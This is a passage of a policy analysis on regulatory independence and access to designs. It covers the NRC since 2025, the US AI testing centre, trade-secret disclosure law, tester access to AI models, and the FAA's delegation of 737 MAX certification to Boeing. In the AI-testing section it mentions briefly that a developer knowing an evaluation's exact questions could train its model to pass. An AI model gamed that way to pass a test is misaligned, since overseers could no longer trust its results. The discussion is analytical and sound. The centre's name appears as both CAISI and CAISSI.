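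The AEC paid for safety research through Shaw's division. Between 1965 and 1968 it diverted or left unspent $12 million of that money, about 8.5% of what Congress had provided, according to reporting in *Science* at the time. The NRC has to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but it still depends on politicians because the White House proposes the total and Congress approves it. The White House plan for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 NRC positions.

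Shaw's office could edit the Idaho scientists' reports, so he did not have to overrule them. An official who controls publication can hide a disagreement without resolving it. A new testing body is therefore better off with a legal duty to publish its findings, with a short list of exceptions, than with a custom of publishing them.

### The NRC since 2025

The 1974 act is still in force, but the White House and the Department of Energy have gained much more influence over the NRC since President Trump returned to office. Executive Order 14215, which he signed on February 18, 2025, extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies. The NRC must now send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office. The NRC told Camacho (2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*) that the public sees a draft only after both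 have agreed on it, and that the president settles any disagreement.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations, set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and reorganize its staff. The NRC had to work on these changes with the budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his cost-cutting team. Energy Department officials joined a steering group that oversees the changes.

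On June 13 the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, to say that his position was terminated. Hanson called the dismissal illegal and "without cause". A White House spokesperson cited none of the statutory grounds for removal and told reporters that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". According to Utility Dive, a Supreme Court ruling that May had already given the president broad latitude to dismiss members of most independent agencies. A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. People familiar with the events told Camacho that she had objected strongly after a White House official made clear at a meeting that the Energy Secretary was in charge. By early 2026 the commission again had five members, with a Republican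 majority and a new chair, Ho Nieh.

The Energy Department has long authorized test reactors at its own laboratories. In June 2025 it also invited companies to build them elsewhere, in a pilot program that requires the department's authorization instead of an NRC license. Nuclear News' *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025) reports the department's promise that designs it approved "can and will be fast-tracked" through the NRC. Accounts differ on whether the NRC would still judge those designs for itself. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators he had pushed back when an Energy Department lawyer said in a meeting that the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" them. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed that the two agencies review designs at the same time.

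In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that lets companies reuse test data and analysis from Energy and Defense Department projects in their license applications. The NRC says it will still review applications independently and that its safety requirements have not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies, fear the rule could bypass civilian oversight, partly because some of the military data may be classified.

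Two rules from November affect the channels through which doubts about core cooling became public. One sets deadlines for contested licensing hearings and ends the NRC staff's duty to provide a hearing file, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Challengers can still request documents under freedom of information law, but they may have less time to do so. The other narrows the work of the ACRS, the committee that pressed the AEC to study core meltdown in the 1960s. The committee would lose its regular reviews of NRC safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, which takes effect in February unless the NRC receives significant objections.

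### The case for speed and the case for independence

The administration argues that the country needs far more electricity and that the NRC has held back the reactors that could supply it. Nieh told a conference in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation" and that regulators must license reactors faster (Acharya, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, 2026). Part of this argument has support outside the White House. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to streamline its reviews. The NRC's inspector general wrote in December 2025 that applying rules for large reactors to small new designs can add delay and cost "without delivering proportional safety benefits" (*The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*, 2025).

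Supporters can also point out that in September the NRC approved construction of the first American BWRX-300, a small reactor, after a 14-month review. It had earlier estimated that such a review would take 36 months. The comparison comes from Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that favors the changes. It also quotes a report by Congress's auditors, who found that most of the people they interviewed were not worried about safety or timeliness despite the NRC's staff losses.

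Critics reply that a regulator taking direction from the White House no longer judges on safety alone. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told Camacho that such a regulator is "not an independent agency". Three current officials said anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. Camacho reports that safety advocates blame the shortage of new reactors on cheap natural gas, a lack of financing and other factors outside the NRC's control. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the changes an experiment to test the theory that overregulation has held nuclear power back. Some advocates of nuclear power also object. The American Nuclear Society said that dismissing commissioners without cause creates uncertainty that could delay new plants, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance warned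 that it could hurt exports.

The critics' claim about political control is well supported, at least for rulemaking, since the NRC itself says the president has the last word. Their claim about safety is harder to assess, because a quick permit does not show that reviewers missed anything and the plants in question have not yet run. The administration's case is weakest where it treats faster reviews and White House control as one policy. Congress asked for faster reviews in 2024 without changing the commission's independence, and White House review has caused delay. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February. The NRC presented its broad overhaul of reactor rules only in September 2026 (Goldberg (2026), in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*), more than six months after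 the deadline for proposals in Trump's order.

### CAISSI and the Commerce Department

CAISI also has a double duty, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. In June 2025 the department told the center to evaluate models for national security risks. It also made the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. UK AISI is in a similar position, since it is part of the department that promotes the British technology sector. Neither body can license a model or refuse one, so a conflict of interest would show up mainly in what they test and publish.

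The White House has already intervened in both the leadership and the publications of the American center. In April 2026 it removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their new models that summer listed weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the American center, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

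In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). On November 8, two former government officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). CAISSI still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing.

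Some people think the move could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year. Being close to the president may matter more for a body with no legal powers than for one that can refuse a license. Critics worry that officials could change or bury its findings to suit the technology industry. CAISSI holds no public hearings, so outsiders would have little chance of learning that its staff disagreed with a decision made above them.

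## Getting access to designs and keeping them secret

Even an independent regulator has to see the design it is judging, but the drawings, test results and production methods it needs are often what a company most wants to hide from competitors. American regulators get this material because companies can't sell their products without handing it over, and because the law restricts what officials may do with it. Outsiders who want to check a regulator's judgment see much less, which has caused long disputes, mostly about drugs.

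### From filed documents to resident inspectors

Regulators rely mostly on documents that companies submit. The agency keeps a reactor vendor's safety analysis report or a drug sponsor's application on file, and officials can consult it years later. But the company writes these documents, so officials may not know what is missing, as when Boeing withheld details of the 737 MAX's flight-control software from the FAA.

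Officials can see more by inspecting records that the company keeps. When the NRC audits a reactor application, its engineers read the calculations behind it at the vendor's offices or in an online reading room that the vendor controls. They generally don't keep copies, so the vendor can show them more than it would be willing to file. But an audit leaves little in the public record, so the NRC requires vendors to formally file any information that its staff rely on for a safety finding. In March 2025, for example, the vendor NuScale filed confidential and public versions of its answers to audit questions about coolant pipe breaks, according to the NRC's *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure for NuScale Power, LLC*.

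Companies also keep secrets from their business partners. A drug maker often buys its active ingredient from a supplier that won't reveal how the ingredient is made. The supplier can send the details straight to the FDA in a drug master file, along with a letter that lets the agency consult the file when it reviews the drug maker's application. The FDA does not approve the file. If reviewers find a fault, they explain it to the supplier and tell the drug maker only that the file is deficient. The FDA can therefore assess a drug when neither company knows everything about how it is made, but the drug maker may face a delay without knowing exactly what is wrong.

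The NRC has the deepest access, because its resident inspectors work full time at every nuclear power plant. The Atomic Energy Commission began a pilot in June 1974, which the NRC continued until October 1976. The NRC assigned the first twenty inspectors of the permanent program in 1978. After Three Mile Island it sped up the expansion and had residents at every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant has at least two, and in 2022 the NRC counted about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them directly.

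Federal rules require the plant to give inspectors office space, with 250 square feet as a guide, and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. Inspectors must still show identification and follow security and radiation controls. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

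An inspector who lives near a plant for years may start to see things as its managers do. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with those employees. It also limited postings to seven years until September 2025, when the commission extended the limit to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). In March 2026 it kept two residents at each plant but approved a leaner inspection program. Together with other changes made or proposed since 2025, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that many inspections found very little. The changes also mean fewer visits by regional teams, so the NRC will depend more on the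 judgment of two residents who may stay at the same plant for ten years.

### What companies get in return

Companies accept these intrusions mainly because they need the approval. The Trade Secrets Act gives them some protection in exchange. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Prosecutions are rare, but the law still affects how officials behave, because they face no comparable penalty for withholding too much information. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their documents.

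The Constitution also protects some trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to publish such data and to use it in judging other companies' applications, with payment to the company that had produced it. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised confidentiality, and the Court held that breaking that promise could amount to a taking. But Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to apply anyway. A new testing body can therefore set fairly demanding terms for disclosure if it sets them before companies submit anything.

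Congress can also protect the value of data without keeping it secret. A generic drug maker normally relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective instead of repeating the trials. Data exclusivity delays this, generally for five years for a drug with a new active ingredient and twelve for a biologic, a medicine made from living cells. Meanwhile, competitors may read whatever data has become public, but they can't use it to get a copy approved in the United States.

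### What the public can ask for

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it got from outside the government. For decades, if a company had been required to submit information, most courts protected it only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain.

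Courts already gave more protection to information that companies volunteered. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a public interest group sought safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had shared with the NRC. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency could withhold volunteered information of a kind its owner would not normally make public. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop sharing such information. The NRC has since withheld other INPO reports in full, citing the same exemption.

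In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test for information that companies must submit, too. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store received in food stamp payments. By six votes to three, the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is necessary. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would also have required proof that disclosure would cause genuine harm.

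Harm still matters, because in 2016 Congress told agencies to withhold records only if they could foresee that release would damage an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist sought trial records on eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy that the FDA had approved despite disagreement among its own staff. A federal appeals court ruled that likely damage to the sponsor's business was enough to justify withholding them. The public's interest in checking a contested approval was not part of the test.

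Each agency also has its own confidentiality rules. Under 49 CFR Part 512, a car maker that wants NHTSA to keep a document secret must mark it and explain why. NHTSA presumes that plans for future models are confidential until the model goes on sale. Under the FDA's stricter rule, 21 CFR 314.430, the agency will not normally confirm that a drug application exists before it approves the drug, unless the sponsor has already made it public. After approval, the FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of new drugs, with redactions, but does not release manufacturing processes or exact formulas. It may release unpublished trial data on request in some cases, such as when the sponsor has given up on the drug.

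### A reactor report from filing to ruling

Under the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 2.390 (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*), a company that wants to keep part of a document secret must ask when it submits the document, mark the relevant passages, give the reason for each and attach an affidavit. The NRC has no duty to look for secrets in unmarked pages. A typical filing therefore contains a full version, a public version without the secret passages and the affidavit, as in NuScale's answers to NRC questions about reactor stability.

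In October 2022 NuScale filed a report on critical heat flux, the point at which steam forming on a fuel rod stops the water from cooling it properly. Engineers predict this point with formulas fitted to experiments, and NuScale wanted to use one of its formulas over a wider range of conditions. The information it asked the NRC to withhold came from Framatome, a French nuclear company. The affidavit claimed that the passages revealed Framatome's research, contained test data and methods that gave Framatome an advantage, and could save a competitor time and money.

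The NRC granted NuScale's request 19 days after the filing, in *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure for NuScale Power, LLC* (2022). The project manager wrote that staff had reviewed the material and decided, "on the basis of the statements in the affidavit", to withhold the full version. The public version went into the NRC's online library. The NRC could still share the secret version with consultants who signed confidentiality agreements. It could also revisit the decision, for instance after a FOIA request, but promised to warn NuScale before releasing anything.

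The rule requires two decisions. The NRC first decides whether the information is confidential, considering whether its owner has kept it private, whether companies normally keep such information private, whether the NRC received it in confidence, and whether it is already public. If the information is confidential, the NRC must then decide whether the public's right to know the basis for a licensing decision outweighs the company's interest. The letter to NuScale gives no separate reasons for the second decision. *Proprietary Determination for NuScale Power, LLC Topical Report TR-141299* (Tesfaye, 2023) notified the company that the NRC had used a standard form to record its ruling on a later report. Neither ruling suggests that the NRC examines the public's interest closely in routine cases.

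If the NRC rejects a company's claim that a document should be kept secret, it must give its reasons and a date on which it will publish the document. The company can ask for the document back unless the NRC has already relied on it in a decision or someone has requested it under FOIA. People with a direct stake in a licensing case may be able to read the secret version under a protective order, and the NRC can hold part of a hearing in private. An outside expert can therefore challenge a calculation but not discuss it publicly.

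The NRC has recently made secrecy easier to claim. In November 2025, citing *Argus Leader*, it stopped considering whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm (Federal Register, *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure*, 2025). The NRC (2026) issued a rule in August that would drop the statement of harm from the affidavit, due to take effect on October 26 unless it drew significant objections. The NRC maintains that the change keeps its balance between secrecy and openness, and the rule does keep the second decision, in which officials weigh the company's interest against the public's. But they can hardly do that if the company doesn't have to say what it would lose. In practice the change may matter little, since the old statements could be vague. In 2011 NuScale described the harm by writing that the information disclosed key aspects of its design, in which it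 had invested "significant human and financial resources".

### The dispute over drug trial reports

A clinical study report is a sponsor's full account of a trial and can run to thousands of pages. Journal articles about the same trial are much shorter, and some trials are never published in a journal. In 2007 two Danish researchers, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who sided with them in 2010, and the EMA agreed to release the reports.

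Reports on the influenza drug Tamiflu strengthened the researchers' case. Governments had stockpiled the drug, partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. Jefferson and colleagues (2014), working for the research network Cochrane, reviewed the full study reports after years of trying to obtain them. They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. A later analysis funded by Tamiflu's maker, Roche, found fewer admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. Both sides could argue from the trial data, which outsiders could not do when they had only the published articles.

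In 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports for new medicines without waiting for a request. It redacts personal details and whatever it accepts as commercially confidential, and it bars readers from using the reports to seek approval for their own drugs. The first reports appeared in October 2016. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote, and resumed in 2023. Redaction takes a lot of staff time, which is one practical argument against publishing everything.

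Two companies went to court over the EMA's earlier policy of releasing documents on request. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on its muscular dystrophy drug, and MSD Animal Health to the release of safety studies of a flea and tick treatment. They argued that the reports should be protected in full because rivals could learn from them how to design a successful application or could use the data in other countries. A legal adviser to the EU's Court of Justice recommended that the court presume such reports confidential. In January 2020 the court rejected that approach and ruled against both companies. A company must identify the particular passages it wants to protect and explain how their release would harm it.

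In the United States, recent debate over secrecy has been about drug rejections. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter that lists the problems. Sponsors usually described these letters to the public in their own words. Lurie and colleagues (2015), who were then at the FDA, compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases covered only 14% of the statements in the letters. The FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 cases, and in 13 of those the company did not mention the request.

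In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs still unapproved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. It redacted trade secrets, but the second batch fits poorly with 21 CFR 314.430, which generally bars the release of information from an application before approval. The policy helps investors and helps patients who might join another trial of a rejected drug. It also means a company can lose some control over its secrets without getting the approval it submitted them for.

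Companies have the stronger case for keeping manufacturing methods secret, because publishing a process lets rivals copy it and tells patients little. Evidence of safety and effectiveness is different, because independent researchers can find mistakes in it and data exclusivity already protects much of its commercial value. Some countries offer no data exclusivity, so a sponsor does take some risk when this evidence is published. But companies have kept applying to the EMA since it started publishing such evidence, and none could easily give up the European market. A threat to withhold information is much more credible where submission is voluntary.

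### What testers of AI models can see

Testing of AI models is voluntary in the United States and Britain. The deepest technical access to a model is access to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes what testers can do with different kinds of access. Testers who have only an interface can send prompts and read the answers. Those who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity and retrain it to see whether its safeguards hide dangerous abilities. Training records and internal documents show how the developer built the model and what the developer already knew about the risks.

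Government testers have had more access to models than the public, but far from full access. In September 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported giving the American and British institutes versions of their models with safeguards removed, along with some confidential details of how the safeguards worked. Neither company reported handing over weights. Developers have good reason to be cautious, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its training. But a secure government site can hold them. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for research. The European Commission has a stronger legal position than the two institutes because the EU's AI Act lets it demand access to general-purpose models, including source code.

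Developers may also control what testers publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got access to GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. A government tester that needs the developer's agreement to get access has little legal leverage to refuse such terms. Under *Critical Mass* and *Argus Leader*, a FOIA request would probably not get much of the developer's material.

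The American government is also keeping its own test secret. The White House has decided not to publish the framework under Executive Order 14409, according to De Mooy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered and also sets the classified threshold, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early. De Mooy puts their number at roughly 100.

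There are good reasons to classify some of this. A published list of dangerous cyber tasks could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. But the government can keep the questions secret and still publish the rules. Export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy argues that the government should likewise protect particular findings but disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. Developers have also complained about the uncertainty. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House official that carries a disclaimer about OpenAI, calls the order a licensing system in practice and argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass.

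In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These embedded evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, and they could see how a developer trains a model instead of testing it only when it is nearly finished. But resident inspectors are government employees, and a plant that keeps them out breaks federal law. Embedded evaluators would have only the rights that the developer grants them, and it could withdraw those rights during a dispute. Their position would be close to that of the NRC's inspectors only if Congress gave them a right of access and a right to report what they find without the company's approval.

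## Letting the manufacturer's employees certify: the FAA and the 737 MAX

A regulator with access to a design still needs enough engineers to study it. The FAA has too few, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Few people outside aviation paid attention to this practice until two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Before it certified the airplane, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification tasks to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

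### From individual delegates to company units

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to a qualified private person, and the agency has done so for more than fifty years. For a long time it mostly appointed individuals. A designated engineering representative was often a specialist on the manufacturer's payroll, in a field such as structures or engines, whom the FAA chose after its engineers had vetted them.

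From the 1950s the government also authorized some companies, as organizations, to approve certain work under several separate programs. The FAA merged these programs into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) with a 2005 rule and completed the change in 2009. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, is the fullest account of the system's part in the MAX's approval. According to the report, the ODA opened delegation to more companies and widened the range of tasks they could take on. A company with an ODA runs a unit of its own employees, called unit members, who make findings for the FAA.

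Under the older system, FAA engineers got to know the individuals they had appointed. Under the ODA, the FAA approved the company's procedures and audited the unit, but the company largely chose the unit's members. In late 2011, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, warned that the ODA had "significantly reduced" the FAA's role in approving the people who worked on its behalf, and that some FAA offices had not dealt with poor performers.

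### How a delegated finding works

Once a manufacturer has drafted its certification plans, the FAA decides which approvals to keep and which to delegate. It intended the ODA for well-understood or low-risk designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on safety-critical and "new and novel" features. But delegation went much further, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

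Company engineers show that a design complies, and an FAA engineer decides whether it does. If the FAA delegates the approval, a unit member employed by the company makes that decision instead. The FAA is still responsible for the result and has to review the unit's work, giving most attention to the riskiest parts.

Boeing appoints, pays and manages its unit members. FAA rules require the company to give them enough time and authority to work without pressure from colleagues. But AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) covers an audit that found unit members with conflicting duties. A whistleblower report by the Senate Commerce Committee describes a delegate who had to prepare engines for the company and also test them for the FAA.

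A single FAA office in Seattle supervised Boeing's unit. In 2019 the office had 45 employees to oversee about 1,500 unit members. Of those employees, 24 were engineers, only six of them senior. In 2021 DOT OIG counted 47 employees, including 25 engineers and technical project managers (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). That is roughly 60 unit members for each of those 25. The same people also had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated.

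FAA supervisors didn't always focus on the greatest safety risks. DOT OIG reported in 2015 that the FAA had no sound way to determine how many staff it needed for oversight, and that the FAA's findings about ODA units often concerned paperwork. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move engineers from early review to audits after approval. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and warned that audits would probably miss unsafe features, which would then be flying on many airplanes.

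### How Boeing changed MCAS

Boeing first applied for approval of the MAX in January 2012, according to DOT OIG (2020). It wanted a more fuel-efficient airplane to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and it wanted to certify the MAX as an amended version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the FAA's rule on changed products, Boeing had to show that the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected met the applicable standards, but it did not have to reassess the rest of the airplane.

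The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted farther forward. In some conditions they tended to push the nose up, and the wing can stall if the nose rises too far. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could swivel the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose without any action by the pilots.

In its first form, MCAS worked only in sharp, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly, and it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. It activated only when it detected both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. The stabilizer has less effect in slower air, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5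 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, since a slow stall does not produce high g-forces. A single angle-of-attack sensor could now activate the system, although the airplane carried two.

MCAS could also act again after a pilot had corrected it. FAA (2022) lists the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement among the safety issues it reviewed before letting the airplane return to service. On both accident flights, a false reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

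### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Certification rules require a manufacturer to rate each possible failure by its effects, using ratings that include major, hazardous and catastrophic. A worse rating requires stronger protection, and the design must not let a single fault cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allowed the company to rely on one sensor.

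To justify that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. But according to the House report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic". Several unit members knew of the test, but nobody told the FAA.

A whistleblower later tested three crews on a similar failure in a simulator of the older 737, which had no MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's December 2020 report. All three recovered, but none identified the problem within four seconds. The trial was informal and too small to establish how long a typical pilot needs.

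After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the flight controls. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" during certification. The team found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to match, and had not examined how the changes might affect crews' workload. A failed sensor could trigger several alarms at once, which the crew would have to interpret while the airplane kept pitching down.

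### What the FAA knew, and when it delegated the finding

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX program's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the plans for the flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA certified the airplane in March 2017.

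Delegation therefore grew in the same years that Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Anyone who relied on the early safety documents to judge the plans routine would have been assessing a much weaker system. The technical review found that Boeing never assessed MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent to the FAA. The information was scattered across many files, which made it hard even for the reviewers to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

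A separate group at the FAA decided what training pilots would need. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it removed MCAS from the draft operating manual. The review concluded that the group was not fully aware of the system and could not properly assess the training. In a settlement with federal prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

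DOT OIG concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Two MAX airplanes crashed within about two years of the model's approval under that process.

### Was delegation to blame?

The House staff blamed "excessive" delegation and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. The technical review was more cautious. Its members wrote that the amount of delegation does not by itself make an airplane less safe if the regulator stays engaged. They concluded that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

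A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended the process. The experts it interviewed said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer airplane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new type would have had to meet modern crew-alert standards that the MAX avoided.

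More FAA engineers reading the same outdated documents might well have missed the danger too. Some findings that the agency kept for itself, rather than delegating, also went wrong. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on protecting the MAX's rudder cables and on the Boeing 787's lightning protection. When batteries caught fire on two 787s in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment and that the FAA had missed the gap in its review.

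The stronger charge against delegation is that the FAA learned less about the airplane when it delegated a finding. The House investigators found several cases in which unit members knew of a safety problem and raised it inside Boeing, but did not tell the FAA because no rule required it. An FAA engineer making the same finding would have worked for the agency and had reason to ask what had changed since the last set of documents.

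### The case for delegation

The FAA could not take all this work back quickly. Boeing's unit alone had more than thirty times as many people as the FAA office that supervised it. Even if many unit members spent only part of their time on FAA work, the agency would have to hire hundreds of engineers to replace them. Otherwise, manufacturers would wait longer for approvals, including those for safety improvements.

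Unit members also know the product. An engineer who has worked on flight controls for twenty years can see problems that an outsider would need months to find. The review noted that some FAA engineers in the Seattle office had limited experience with key MAX technology. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reasons.

The FAA's defenders rely most on the safety record. The agency reported in August 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% over twenty years. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. After the second crash, the FAA's acting head told foreign regulators that the United States had 90 million flights in ten years, carrying seven billion passengers, with one fatality.

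This record is strong evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but weaker evidence for the ODA in particular. Most airliners in service during those years had designs that the FAA approved before 2009, and better training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduced accidents. Both MAX crashes happened abroad, so the American figures don't include them. Two important Boeing programs that fell partly or wholly under the ODA, the 787 and the MAX, were grounded. However, the House investigators looked only at Boeing's unit, so their findings can't show that the ODA works badly at other manufacturers.

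### Pressure on the people who sign

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, and 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". The survey does not show how many of them changed a finding as a result. But the FAA depended on these people to refuse designs that did not comply, and their managers had deadlines to meet.

The FAA had known about the problem for some time. At the end of 2015 it settled a group of enforcement cases against Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company broke the terms. The agreement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA from advocating for the company. In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalties because Boeing had missed its targets. Boeing paid about $1.2 million more to settle two other cases over alleged pressure on ODA unit members or interference with their work. These sums were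 tiny next to Boeing's 2018 gross profit of nearly $20 billion.

In a 2021 FAA survey, some members of Boeing's unit described conflicts of interest and pressure from other staff. The manager of the FAA's Boeing office wrote to the company that the way it appointed and managed unit members gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

FAA staff also doubted the arrangement. In a draft survey from February 2020, 54% of respondents in the agency's aircraft certification service said that it did not delegate appropriately, and 56% said that it was under too much outside influence. FAA specialists, who had seen managers side with the manufacturer, therefore faced some pressure similar to that on unit members.

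### The 2020 reform act

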